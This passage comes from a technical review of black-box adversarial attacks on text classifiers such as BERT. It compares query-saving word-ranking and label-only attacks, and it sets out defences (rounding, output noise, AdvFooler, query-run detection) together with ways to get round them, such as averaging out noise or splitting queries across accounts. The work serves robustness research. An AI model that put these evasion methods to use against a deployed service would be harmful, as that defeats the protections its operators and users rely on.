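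Hossam and colleagues' learned ranking saved 107 queries per IMDB review on BERT, or 11%, although skipping the ranking queries should have saved about 215. The saving was probably smaller because the learned ranking is less accurate, so the attacker has to change more words. The average number of changed words rose from 18.7 to 22.0 on BERT and from 5.8 to 9.1 on the convolutional network, where the attack saved only 40 queries. On 20-word snippets, ranking takes few queries to begin with, and the attack on BERT used slightly more queries than TextFooler.

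Accuracy after the attack was about the same as with TextFooler. But the published results use the dataset that worked best for each target. An attacker would have to guess which dataset to train on, or use queries to find out.

In the follow-up *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) trained the selector on the target classifier's outputs instead of the dataset's labels. When they queried the classifier with texts from the other dataset, the average number of queries per IMDB review fell from 403 to 346 on the convolutional network but rose from 440 to 653 on the recurrent one.

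They also tried training on the target's answers to 5,000 of its own test texts. On the convolutional network, this saved 20 queries per IMDB review, so the savings would offset the 5,000 training queries after about 250 reviews. On the recurrent network, the attack needed four more queries per review than before.

### Attention and hashing

Maheshwary and colleagues object to deletion scores because deleting a word changes the meaning of the text. Like PWWS, their attack tests substitutes instead, but it tests only some of them.

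The first half of a word's score comes from an attention model, a classifier that computes a weight α_i for each word as part of its prediction. Maheshwary and colleagues trained it on Yelp reviews to attack an IMDB classifier, and on IMDB reviews to attack a Yelp classifier. One run on the attacker's computer gives the weights for the whole text.

The second half comes from the target. For each word, the attacker makes a copy of the text with each permitted synonym and converts the copies into sentence embeddings. A method called locality-sensitive hashing then sorts similar embeddings into groups:

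1. Draw five random vectors.
2. For each embedding, write down 1 or 0 for each vector, depending on whether the dot product of the two is negative (0) or not (1).
3. Put embeddings with the same five digits in one group.
4. Send the target one randomly chosen text from each group.

The word's final score is α_i × P_i, where P_i is the largest fall in confidence among these texts. If "slow", "boring", "tedious" and "dreary" land in one group of replacements for "dull" and "blunt" lands in another, the attacker can score "dull" with two queries, one per group, instead of five.

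Two embeddings separated by an angle θ get the same digit with probability 1 − θ/π. At an angle of 10 degrees, the probability is 0.944 for one digit and 0.944^5, or about 0.75, for all five. To get better groups, the attack repeats the hashing 15 times and keeps the round with the fewest groups.

Maheshwary and colleagues calculate the chance that the two texts never share a group as (1 − 0.75)^15, which is less than one in a hundred million. But the attack uses only one of the 15 rounds, so this figure is little help in judging whether the two texts share a group in that round.

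With two groups per word, ranking the example review takes 432 queries. PWWS needs 1,296 for the same stage, while deletion scores need only 216. The attack still used 34% fewer queries than TextFooler on IMDB reviews with BERT, probably partly because it ignores stop words and words without an acceptable synonym. It also changed fewer words, 6.9% compared with 9.0% for TextFooler.

The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues used 64% fewer queries than PWWS, but its success rate was slightly lower (96.4% instead of 97.5%) and its perturbation rate was higher (7.5% instead of 5.2%). They also report an average query reduction of 75%, which is less informative because it includes comparisons with particle swarm search and a genetic algorithm, where the reductions on IMDB with BERT were 99% and 95%. They claim at least 33% fewer queries than TextFooler, but in their own results the reduction was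 28% for Yelp reviews with a recurrent network and 12% for sentence pairs with BERT.

They tested the two halves separately, using BERT, IMDB reviews and PWWS's substitutes:

| Ranking | Success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 13.3% | 508 |
| Attention only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851 |
| Hashing only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 695 |
| Both | 96.4% | 7.5% | 563 |

The second row is hard to explain because this version used 68% more queries than the first. It should have used fewer, since attention weights take no queries and led to fewer changes than a random order. Perhaps the researchers removed only the grouping and still sent the target every synonym, in which case the row does not measure the effect of attention alone.

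The difference between the first and last rows is clearer. The full ranking took 55 more queries than the random order, but it raised the success rate by about six percentage points and nearly halved the number of changed words. It did particularly well with a limit of 1,000 queries per review, fooling BERT on at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best competing search did.

This method needs the most components of the four: an attention model trained on similar labelled data and a sentence encoder that processes every synonym of every word. It still queries the target for each word that has an acceptable synonym, so the number of queries grows with the length of the text. The grouping also saves few queries when words have only one or two synonyms.

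### Reusing earlier results

BufferSearch uses TextFooler's ranking unchanged but makes fewer queries in the replacement step. It relies on the same words appearing in many reviews. Each time it tries a substitute, it records the original word, the label, the substitute and the fall in confidence.

When "dull" appears in another negative review, BufferSearch sorts the recorded substitutes by their average effect. It takes the one at the 30% mark as a benchmark, which would be the 15th best of 50. It then tries only the substitutes that have done significantly better than this benchmark, according to Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages:

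t = (m_c − m_b) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_b²/n_b)

Here m is the average fall in confidence, s² is its variance and n is the number of trials, for the candidate c and the benchmark b. A candidate passes if t is large enough. At most about 30% of the substitutes can pass, so a word with 50 substitutes takes at most 15 queries.

Lv and colleagues' BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler, averaged over three classifiers and three datasets. The reduction was 40% to 47% on snippets but only 22% to 28% on IMDB reviews, the opposite of the pattern with Explain2Attack. Long texts need more ranking queries, which BufferSearch doesn't reduce. If ranking took 216 of TextFooler's 694 queries for an IMDB review with BERT, BufferSearch cut the remaining queries by about 40%. BERT's accuracy fell to 11.7% under BufferSearch and 11.2% under TextFooler.

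BufferSearch needs no labelled data or second model, but it needs many texts. An attacker with a single review has no history to use, and so needs as many queries as TextFooler. Records from 10,000 texts worked only slightly better than records from 1,000.

The printed algorithm also has a gap at the start, because its test needs a variance, which takes at least two trials, and each substitute has had only one after a word's first appearance. Later, the algorithm may drop a good substitute that did badly in its first few trials and never try it again.

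Lv and colleagues left Explain2Attack out of their comparison because it learns to rank words, while their own method shortens the list of substitutes. The two could in principle be combined, though they did not test this. An attacker with no training data and no earlier texts has to reduce the number of queries used in the ranking itself, as BinarySelect later did by repeatedly halving the text.

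## 2020 to 2026: services that withhold or distort the scores

Almost all the searches described so far use a confidence score after each change to the text. A service can withhold the scores by returning only a label, or distort them by rounding or adding noise. These measures usually increase the number of queries a search needs, but attackers can get around each of them to some extent.

### Ranking sentences from labels alone

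Without scores, an attacker learns something from an edit only if the edit changes the label. Saxena built TextDecepter around this limitation. It assembles shorter texts that lie close to the boundary between two labels, where a single sentence or word can make the difference. It ranks sentences as follows:

1. Send each sentence alone. Put the sentences that get the original label in group A and the others in group B.
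2. Join the sentences of group B into one text. If the effects of sentences add up, this text should have the opposite label.
3. Add each sentence of group A to that text in turn. A sentence that brings back the original label gets the top rank, level 1.
4. Add the remaining sentences of group A in pairs, then in threes, and so on. A sentence that brings back the label only as part of a group of k gets level k.

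In the four-sentence review from the TextBugger example, the sentences had "negative" scores of 0.55, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.90. An attacker who sees only labels gets "negative" three times and "positive" once, so group B contains only the praise for the young lead. Suppose adding the opening sentence to this praise leaves its label positive, but adding either the sentence about the awful story or the one about wanting to leave changes it to negative. Those last two sentences then tie at level 1. This takes eight queries, including one for the whole review. With scores, five queries would have been enough and there would have been no tie.

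The gap widens quickly in longer reviews. A typical 12-sentence negative review has about seven negative sentences, which can be combined in 2^7 − 1 = 127 ways, so the ranking could take up to 140 queries, compared with 13 when the attacker can read scores. With 20 negative sentences, there are more than a million combinations. Saxena measured roughly six to ten queries per word for the whole attack, so most reviews probably require only a few of these combinations.

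The method gives no ranking when every sentence has the original label. Group B is then empty, so step 3 again tests each sentence alone and puts all of them at level 1.

TextDecepter ranks words by part of speech, which requires no queries. When it tries a synonym, it checks whether the label changes for the whole review, the sentence alone, or one of the combined texts from steps 3 and 4. The combined texts mix sentences with opposing labels, so they can show progress even when the label of the whole review stays the same. Saxena also tested a version that accepted a synonym only if it changed the label of the whole review. That version lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 88.3% to 63.2%, while the full attack lowered it to 30.9%.

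Saxena tested TextDecepter on the classifiers and reviews that Jin and colleagues used for TextFooler, so the two attacks are fairly comparable. Against BERT on IMDB, TextDecepter succeeded on 65% of the reviews with about 1,720 queries each. TextFooler, which uses confidence scores, succeeded on about 85% with 1,134 queries each. TextDecepter changed fewer words (2.1% compared with 6.1%), partly because it undoes unnecessary replacements.

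### Starting from a text that already fools the classifier

Many later label-only attacks first replace random words with synonyms until the label changes, which can badly damage the text. They then restore original words or try closer synonyms, keeping a change only if the label is still wrong. The attacker can therefore use the label alone to check whether the text can move closer to the original and still be misclassified.

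The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next edit. According to Liang and colleagues, TextHacker (2022) keeps a table of word importance and updates it based on which edits have changed the label. According to Guo and colleagues, HQA-Attack (2024) predicts a useful direction of change for each word and tests one synonym that represents that direction, instead of querying every synonym.

Guo and colleagues object that such attacks settle one word at a time and never return to it. Their own attack, LBA, starts in the same way but then samples. It picks one of the changed words at random, proposes a different synonym and calculates an acceptance rate on the attacker's computer:

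α = min(1, [π(x') × g(x* | x')] / [π(x*) × g(x' | x*)])

Here x* is the current text and x' is the proposed one. The function π is larger for fluent texts that stay close to the original, and for changes to words that have often helped to change the label. The function g depends on how similar each text is to the original. LBA discards many weak proposals at this step, before querying the service. It sends the others to the service and, whenever the classifier mislabels one, tries to restore more of the original words.

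PivotAttack, by Liang and colleagues, starts from the original text instead. It searches for a "pivot set", a small group of words that preserves the label in at least 85% of trials when the attack keeps them and randomly blanks out others. It then replaces these words. In the film-review snippet "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the pivot set was "great" and "character".

### Label-only results with few queries

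The table gives some of the 2026 results.

| Attack | Classifier | Texts | Query budget | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | BERT | Snippets | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| LBA | BERT | Yelp reviews | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| LBA | BERT | IMDB reviews | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| LBA | BERT | IMDB reviews | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% |
| LBA | A small GPT-4o model | Snippets | 50 | 71.7% | 19.8% |
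| PivotAttack | BERT | Snippets | 100 | 47.5% | 5.9% |
| PivotAttack | BERT | Yelp reviews | 100 | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| PivotAttack | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Snippets | 100 | 32.1% | 6.4% |

The two attacks' success rates are not comparable, because PivotAttack limits the share of words it may change. LBA's success rates are also little evidence of how well its sampling works, because all the label-only attacks in Guo and colleagues' experiments used the same random start and had the same success rate. LBA did damage the texts less than the other label-only attacks. On IMDB reviews with 400 queries, it changed 4.2% of the words, while the next best label-only attack changed 14.1%.

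LBA also did better than two attacks that used scores. With 400 queries per IMDB review, TextFooler succeeded on 40% and TextBugger on 45%, and they changed similar shares of the words (3.1% and 4.7%). Access to scores is not itself a disadvantage, because an attacker can always ignore them. TextFooler probably did worse because ranking every word in an average review takes more than half of the 400 queries before the first edit. An attack that used scores to refine LBA's random start might do better still.

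LBA's results on snippets are less impressive. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts of each kind and gave the original label to 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the snippets. At the budget used for this test, LBA changed one word in eight, which may often change what a short sentence means.

PivotAttack had too few queries to rank words well. It can use 80 of its 100 queries to find the pivot set, but an average Yelp review has 133 words. Its published error bound is also weak. With the settings Liang and colleagues used, it guarantees only a 15% chance that the chosen set's rate of preserving the label is within 90 percentage points of the best set's.

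A direct test also suggests that the ranking had a modest effect. Against a recurrent network, choosing the pivot words at random lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 46.0% on snippets and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews. PivotAttack also did not always beat rival attacks. Against BERT, HyGloadAttack matched it on Yelp reviews and did slightly better on Amazon reviews (16.3% compared with 15.5%).

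### Rounding the scores

A service can keep returning scores but round them to fewer digits. Rounding to two decimals hides nearly all deletion scores well below 0.01, and in a long review most words may have scores that small. If the true score is 0.964, the service returns 0.96, and a deletion that lowers the true score changes the returned one only if the drop is more than about 0.009.

A small effect can sometimes still show up in a rounded score. If the true score is 0.956, a fall of 0.002 changes the reported score from 0.96 to 0.95. The attacker can exploit this by adding neutral sentences until the true score is just above a rounding threshold. More small effects then become visible, although they still look equal in size.

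Rounding should harm the sentence stage of a two-stage search less than the word stage. In the four-sentence example, the sentence scores are still clearly different when rounded to two decimals. If the attacker can't rank the words in the top-ranked sentence, they can try edits on every word instead. For an 18-word sentence with five possible edits per word, this takes at most 90 queries.

### Adding noise to the scores

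A service can also add a small random error to each score. If it draws a new error for every query, the attacker can send the same text several times and average the answers. Let s be the standard deviation of the error. The average of n answers then has a standard error of s/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To separate two words whose true deletion scores differ by d, with a margin of z standard errors, the attacker needs

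n = 2z²s²/d²

repeats of each query. For s = 0.02, d = 0.01 and z = 2, this comes to 32. A single query for each word would put the two in the wrong order about 36% of the time, and 32 repeats reduce this to about 2%. The error in the score of the original review has no effect on the ranking as long as the attacker uses the same measurement for every word.

If the attacker repeated every query 32 times, flat ranking of the 216-word example review with ten edits would take 8,544 queries instead of 267, and the two-stage search that covers two sentences would take 3,168 instead of 99. The two-stage search would then save 5,376 queries instead of 168.

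An attacker can usually query everything once and then repeat only the close cases, because the number of repeats needed falls with the square of the difference between two scores. Under the same noise, one query each is enough to separate sentence scores of 0.98 and 0.90, while two words with deletion scores of 0.08 and 0.05 take four repeats each. Noise therefore disrupts the ranking of words in long reviews most, because the differences there are small.

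The noise must also leave the service useful to ordinary customers. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, and Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, studied this for image classifiers. They asked how much noise a service can add to each class's score without changing the winning label more than a fraction K of the time. Suppose that the winning score is ahead of another by δ. The largest permitted standard deviation is

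σ = −δ / (√2 × Φ⁻¹(K))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Both papers print a different formula, σ² = −δ / (2Φ⁻¹(K)), because they divide by a variance where they should divide by a standard deviation. The error matters. For a review scored 0.55 and 0.45, a limit of 1% allows a standard deviation of 0.03. The printed formula allows 0.15, which would change the label about 31% of the time. A service can avoid the problem by choosing the label before it adds the noise, but the scores will then sometimes contradict the label.

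Park and colleagues report that noise cut the success rate of one black-box attack on images to 0%. The result probably doesn't carry over to word searches. The image attack estimates a slope by changing a pixel by h = 0.0001 in each direction and dividing the difference in the results by 2h, which multiplies any noise by 5,000. Deletion scores don't use this division, and removing a whole word usually has a much larger effect than changing one pixel slightly.

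### Noise that stays the same for the same text

A service can defeat simple averaging by making the error depend on the text. It calculates the error from the text and a secret key, so the error looks random but is always the same for that text. If the attacker sends a review 32 times, the service returns the same score 32 times, and the average contains the full error. In the example above, the risk of ranking the two words in the wrong order stays at 36% however often the attacker repeats the queries. Customers also benefit because the same text always gets the same score.

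The attacker can respond with near-copies that contain an extra space or a different dash. Each copy has its own error, so if the classifier treats the copies almost alike, averaging their scores works again. The service can standardise spaces, punctuation and capitals before it calculates the error. The attacker then has to vary the words, which may change the true score.

Fixed noise still doesn't hide large differences. If deleting "dull" lowers the score by 0.15 and deleting "plot" lowers it by 0.01, an error of 0.02 will almost never reverse their order.

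### AdvFooler: noise inside the classifier

The AdvFooler defence adds noise to the classifier's internal calculations instead of its answers. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) designed it for models such as BERT, which represent a text as lists of numbers and transform them in a series of layers. At each layer, AdvFooler adds normally distributed random numbers to these lists, drawing new ones for every query. The model needs no retraining.

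How well noise protects a model depends on where it is added. BERT puts a marker at the start of each text and computes the label from that marker's final list of numbers. On IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler, BERT had 49.1% accuracy with noise added to the marker's list after each layer's attention step, which combines information from different words. Accuracy was 30.2% when Hoang and colleagues added noise at the same step for every word, and 27.8% with noise in the initial word embeddings.

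For small noise, a word's deletion score becomes approximately a normal random variable centred on its true value, with variance

ν(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

where ν is the variance of the added noise, and a and b measure how sensitive the score is to that noise for the full text and for the text without the word. The printed theorem leaves out the squares, which seems to be a slip. If the resulting error is large compared with the differences between words, the attack edits the wrong ones. In one news item, "Airlines" was the most important word without noise, but "Yesterday" took its place with noise.

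Hoang and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives accuracy on IMDB reviews for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. BERT-Attack is a synonym attack that uses a BERT model to suggest replacements.

| Attack | BERT: no noise | BERT: AdvFooler | RoBERTa: no noise | RoBERTa: AdvFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 91.9% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
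| TextBugger | 9.2% | 42.4% | 6.9% | 62.2% |
| TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 11.4% | 63.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 8.9% | 40.7% | 8.2% | 49.4% |

On BERT, the average number of queries rose from 439 to 2,759 for TextFooler and from 500 to 3,261 for TextBugger. Ranking takes the same number of queries with or without noise, so the extra queries came from the replacement step. All the attacks came from the TextAttack library, whose version of TextBugger has no sentence stage, so the experiment didn't test how this noise affects sentence ranking.

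The protection was weaker on news items, where AdvFooler's noise raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 36.8% to 50.1%. Adding the noise to one adversarial training method worked better there, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 63.2%. On IMDB reviews, the same combination reached 50.3%, barely more than noise alone.

Hoang and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that accuracy on ordinary texts would fall by no more than one percentage point. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on news items, they report a fall of 0.53 points, but the listed accuracies, 95.14% and 93.67%, differ by 1.47 points. The other entries in that column fit an original accuracy of 94.20%, so the 95.14% may be a misprint.

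Confidence scores also stayed usable. On IMDB reviews, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose only from 6.3% to 6.9%, and processing the test set took 77 seconds instead of 75. SAFER, a rival defence, takes a vote over the model's predictions on many randomly reworded copies of each text. It gave BERT slightly higher accuracy under attack on the same reviews but took 1,772 seconds.

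Too much noise makes a classifier easier to attack, because the noise alone can change the label. Hoang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack first rose with the amount of noise and then fell. In an extreme case, RanMASK, a defence that hides random words and relies on voting, fell to 0% accuracy on news items under all three attacks when the vote was removed.

The noise also hinders attackers who see only labels. An attack that moves a text back toward the original may stop at a version that fooled the classifier only by chance. To exclude such cases, Hoang and colleagues classified each finished text five times and used the most common label. The success rate of one label-only attack fell from 38% to between 6% and 15%, depending on the amount of noise.

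Because AdvFooler draws new noise each time, an attacker can average it out. Under the original query limit, averaging weakened the attack. TextBugger ran out of queries and left BERT with 72.2% accuracy on news items, compared with 50.1% without averaging. With ten times as many queries, TextBugger with averaging lowered accuracy to 40.5%. TextBugger lowered accuracy to 35.2% when there was no defence, so averaging undid about two thirds of the protection.

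On IMDB reviews, averaging with the higher limit lowered accuracy only from 42.4% to 38.6%, well above the 9.2% without noise. This may be because differences between words are smaller in long texts. The original limit was already high, at 50 queries per word, and the tenfold increase allows 108,000 queries for the 216-word example review.

The corresponding result for TextFooler on IMDB reviews is unclear because the table on averaging gives the accuracy without averaging as 40.7%, but the main results give 49.1%. The 40.7% may be a copying error, since it is the figure for BERT-Attack. With the higher limit, accuracy was 41.2%, which is an improvement for the attacker only if 49.1% is right.

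### Extreme confidence that looks like robustness

A classifier can also hide useful score differences unintentionally. Raina and colleagues (2024) argue in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that a model with extreme confidence can appear to resist attacks because the search no longer gets a useful signal. Much of this apparent robustness disappears if the attacker first rescales the confidence to a more ordinary range.

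With two labels, the calculation is simple. Suppose that an overconfident version of a classifier multiplies the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of every confidence score p by ten. In the nine-word review about the dull plot, the "negative" scores then change as follows:

| Text sent | Original score | Distance of the new score from 1 | New score, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.96 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.00 |
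| Without "plot" | 0.95 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.00 |
| Without "flat" | 0.88 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 |
| Without "dull" | 0.81 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 |

Multiplying log-odds by a positive number doesn't change which of two scores is higher, so the words stay in the same order. An attacker with enough digits could even recover the original scores. The harm comes from lost precision, since all four answers are equal at two decimals. Even without deliberate rounding, storing the scores as 32-bit numbers rounds the first three to 1.

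The score for "positive" may contain information that is missing from the score for "negative". A 32-bit number can store 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so an attacker can still get the ranking if the service prints very small scores in full, but not if it rounds both scores.

The rule about order has exceptions. PWWS multiplies two measurements based on the scores, so rescaling the scores can change its ranking. With three labels, rescaling can change even the order given by the plain deletion score. For example, if deleting one word gives scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and deleting another gives 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, with the original label first each time, the second deletion lowers the original label's score more. If the classifier raises every score to the tenth power and then rescales the results to add up to 1, the original label gets about 0.90 after the first deletion and 0.996 after the second, so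 the first deletion now lowers its score more.

Rescaling the scores can easily make a classifier seem more robust than it is. With two labels, the rescaling doesn't move the boundary between them, so the edits that would change the label still exist. An attacker can find them with a label-only attack, or prepare the text on a local model.

### Recognising runs of similar queries

A service can also look for the search itself, without changing its answers. Flat ranking is easy to spot because it sends 216 near-copies of the example review. The review contains 212 overlapping five-word sequences, and a copy missing one word from the middle still shares 207 of them. A two-stage search sends fewer near-copies of the whole review, but its 12 single-sentence queries all repeat parts of a longer text from the same customer. PivotAttack's copies share fewer long sequences with the review, but their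 blanks are easy to notice.

None of Guo and colleagues' low-budget experiments includes a detector, so their results don't show whether 400 queries would go unnoticed.

False alarms are the main difficulty. An author may check a review after each small revision, a shop may send hundreds of comments written from the same template, and software may resend a text after a failed connection. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100,000 customers are running attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 95 attackers and 999 ordinary customers, so about 91% of the alarms will be false. (These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever attackers are rare.)

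An attacker can also divide the queries among several accounts. With ten accounts, a two-stage search of 99 queries needs only about ten from each. To detect this, the service has to compare texts from different customers, which takes more computing and may raise privacy concerns. It will also find more innocent matches, because many people submit the same quotations and press releases.

The service can reduce the harm of a false alarm by responding mildly, for example by returning only labels to a flagged account for a day instead of closing the account. Many ordinary customers would hardly notice, but an attacker would have to switch to a label-only search.

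## 2024 to 2026: searching by halves, thirds and sentences

Where a service still returns precise confidence scores, an attacker can find an important word with far fewer queries than flat ranking needs. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, did this by repeatedly halving the text. They wanted to help researchers who test classifiers without powerful computers and struggle to run hundreds of queries per text.

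### Halving the text

BinarySelect finds its first word as follows:

1. Send the whole text to get F_y(x).
2. Divide the text into two halves. Send the text without the first half, then the text without the second.
3. Choose the half whose removal lowers the original label's confidence more.
4. Divide that half in two, remove each part from the whole text in turn, and choose again. Continue until one word is left.

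Halving reduces the 216-word example review to pieces of 108, 54, 27, 14, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1 word. These eight splits take two queries each, or 16 in total, not counting the one for the original text. A text of W words takes about log2(W) splits, or about 2 log2(W) queries, so doubling its length adds only two queries. The table compares halving with the other ways of finding one word; its figures for halving are upper limits.

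| Words in the review | Flat ranking | Best sentence, then best word | Best block, then best word | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 216 | 30 | 29 | 16 |
| 2,160 | 2,160 | 138 | 93 | 24 |
| 21,600 | 21,600 | 1,218 | 294 | 30 |

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead sends each half alone and continues searching the half that gets the lower score. At the first split this is the wrong half, because sending the first half alone is the same as removing the second. The paper's prose and diagrams describe removal, so the pseudocode is probably a mistake.

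### From the first word to the tenth

An attack usually has to change several words, so BinarySelect stores every score in a tree, with the whole text at the top and its pieces below. It finds the next word by going to the unexplored piece whose removal gave the lowest confidence and splitting from there. This takes no more queries if that piece is a single word, and up to 14 if it is the other half of the example review.

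Finding ten words in an average IMDB review can take up to 16 + 14 + (2 × 12) + (4 × 10) + (2 × 8) = 110 queries. Ghosh and Rusert calculate 72 for an unfavourable case because they assume that the unexplored piece is half as large each time. However, after the search has entered both halves, two untouched quarters remain, and later four untouched eighths.

Their measurements were well below both figures. They ran both searches on 1,000 IMDB reviews and 1,000 short news texts from AG News, with ALBERT, a variant of BERT, as the classifier.

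| Words found | IMDB reviews | News items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 queries | 12.5 queries |
| 5 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 35.9 |
| Flat ranking, all words | 230.6 | 39.5 |

Finding a tenth word in a review took fewer than three additional queries. On news items, halving had lost nearly all of its advantage by the tenth word.

If the attacker needs every word, halving takes more queries than flat ranking. Cutting W words into single words takes W − 1 splits, and therefore 2(W − 1) queries. For the example review, that is 430 queries, almost twice the 216 that flat ranking takes.

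### How halving can lose the best word

Suppose a classifier labels the review "Charming lead, awful script. Slow, flat, dull ending." negative with a confidence of 0.95 (the numbers are invented):

| Text removed | Confidence in "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| "Charming lead, awful script" | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| "Slow, flat, dull ending" | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| "Slow, flat" | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| "dull ending" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
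| "Slow" | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| "flat" | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| "awful" | 0.62 | 0.33 |

BinarySelect sends the first six of these texts and picks "slow", with a deletion score of 0.06. It never tests "awful", which has by far the highest score, because removing the first half also removes "charming", and the two effects nearly cancel. If the search continues, it finds "dull" second, "flat" third and "awful" fourth. By then it has used 12 queries, while flat ranking would have put "awful" first with eight.

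Repeated evidence can cause errors in halving, as it does in flat ranking, if "terrible" is in one half and "awful" in the other. But if both are in the same half, removing that half shows their combined effect, so BinarySelect can sometimes choose a better word than flat ranking does. Its first queries are its least natural because they leave out half the review, and scores for such fragments may provide little information about the complete text.

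Ghosh and Rusert checked how often BinarySelect agrees with flat ranking. In 583 of the 1,000 reviews, BinarySelect's top ten words did not include the word that flat ranking put first. Ten randomly chosen words missed it in 921 reviews. On news items, the figures were 255 for BinarySelect and 647 for random choice. The top-ten lists from BinarySelect and flat ranking shared an average of 3.7 words on reviews and 5.7 on news items. These numbers measure agreement with flat ranking, which has its own faults, so only running an attack can show which list is more useful.

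### BinarySelect in an attack

Ghosh and Rusert gave both searches the same replacement step, which tried every WordNet synonym of the chosen word. The attack had a limit on the number of changed words but, as they describe it, no similarity threshold. These are the results for BERT on IMDB reviews, where its accuracy before the attack was 97.9%:

| Most words the attack may change | Flat ranking: accuracy, queries | BinarySelect: accuracy, queries |
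|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.5%, 265 | 87.3%, 82 |
| 15 | 54.4%, 317 | 70.0%, 173 |
| 30 | 38.5%, 373 | 53.7%, 268 |
| 50 | 24.9%, 425 | 37.7%, 361 |
| No limit | 3.8%, 578 | 4.8%, 746 |

At every limit on the number of words changed, BinarySelect reduced accuracy less than flat ranking did, but it reduced accuracy more when both searches had few queries. With about 265 queries, flat ranking could change five words and left BERT with 76.5% accuracy, while BinarySelect could change 30 and left it with 53.7%. The two were level at around 365 queries, and beyond that flat ranking was better. BinarySelect's advantage with few queries required changing more of the text.

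The loss was smaller on Yelp reviews. With at most 15 edits, BERT's accuracy was 47.2% under flat ranking and 52.6% under BinarySelect, while the average number of queries fell from 222 to 150. If those averages cover all the texts attacked, flat ranking used about 420 queries per success and BinarySelect about 320. On news items, BinarySelect used slightly more queries than flat ranking (127 compared with 125) and succeeded slightly less often.

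The same pattern appeared in a test on a model that reads single characters. The attack replaced characters in film-review sentences with similar-looking ones. With five edits allowed, BinarySelect cut the queries from 108 to 31, but the model's accuracy after the attack was 56.0% instead of 47.8%. Without a limit on edits, the two searches used about the same number of queries.

The best search therefore depends on how many edits a text will need. Ghosh and Rusert calculated how many queries an attacker could save by knowing this in advance. On IMDB reviews classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, flat ranking without an edit limit averaged 407 queries and BinarySelect averaged 526. Using BinarySelect only for reviews that needed at most 30 edits reduced the average to 341.

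A real attacker doesn't know how many edits a review will need. The classifier's confidence in the original review is a weak clue. It averaged 93.8% for the reviews that needed the fewest edits and 97.7% for those that needed the most. Choosing the search method by this score took at least 419 queries, slightly more than always using flat ranking.

### Thirds, and a switch to flat ranking

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, tried to keep BinarySelect's savings without its losses. Their first change was to allow any number of pieces. Splitting a text into N pieces takes N queries, and reaching a single word takes about log_N(W) splits, so the first word takes about

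N × log_N(W)

queries. Among whole numbers, this is smallest for N = 3. The example review takes 15 queries with thirds, 16 with halves and 18 with sixths.

Thirds also did best of the splits in the experiments. With no limit on edits, attacks on DistilBERT's classification of IMDB reviews took 484 queries with halves, 461 with thirds, 569 with sixths and 732 with 24 pieces. Flat ranking took fewer queries than any of them, at 425.

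The steep rise after thirds is hard to explain. Splitting every piece down to single words takes N(W − 1)/(N − 1) queries, which is 430 for halves and 258 for sixths, so an attack that explores most of a review should need fewer queries when it splits text into more pieces. The published algorithm doesn't specify what happens when a piece has fewer than N words. A program that queried empty pieces would waste many queries.

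Hybrid Select, the second change, stops splitting when a piece is no longer than a tenth of the text and then computes a deletion score for each word in it. Splitting by thirds narrows the example review to 72 words, then 24, then 8 in nine queries, and scoring the eight words takes eight more. The total of 17 is slightly higher than the 15 for splitting by thirds alone, but the attacker gets scores for eight words instead of two or three.

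Dynamic Select chooses N by the length of the text. It learns the best value for each of five length ranges from a separate set of texts, which takes extra queries. The chosen value was 3 for most reviews and 2 for all news items. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, Dynamic Select alone took 456 queries, again more than flat ranking. Combined with Hybrid Select, it took 395. But against GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the combination succeeded on 69% of the reviews, compared with 90% for flat ranking.

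### Deleting a sentence instead of sending it alone

Cutting a review into equal pieces often breaks a sentence in the middle, so Belde and colleagues also tested a version that starts with whole sentences. It removes each sentence from the review in turn, picks the one whose removal lowers the confidence most, and looks for words inside it. A sentence longer than a tenth of the text is split further first. For the example review, this takes 12 queries for the sentences and 18 for the words in the chosen sentence.

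TextBugger's two-stage search also takes 30 queries, but it sends each sentence alone, which tests whether that sentence is enough for the label. The sentence version of Hybrid Select instead removes sentences to test whether the label depends on them. Removal handles context better and, in the earlier example about the cold cinema, would have led the attacker straight to "I did not."

Sending each sentence alone works better than removing one sentence at a time when a review repeats its verdict, as the TextBugger examples showed. It also makes the queries shorter. TextBugger's 12 sentence queries total 216 words, while 12 copies of the review, each missing a different sentence, total 2,376.

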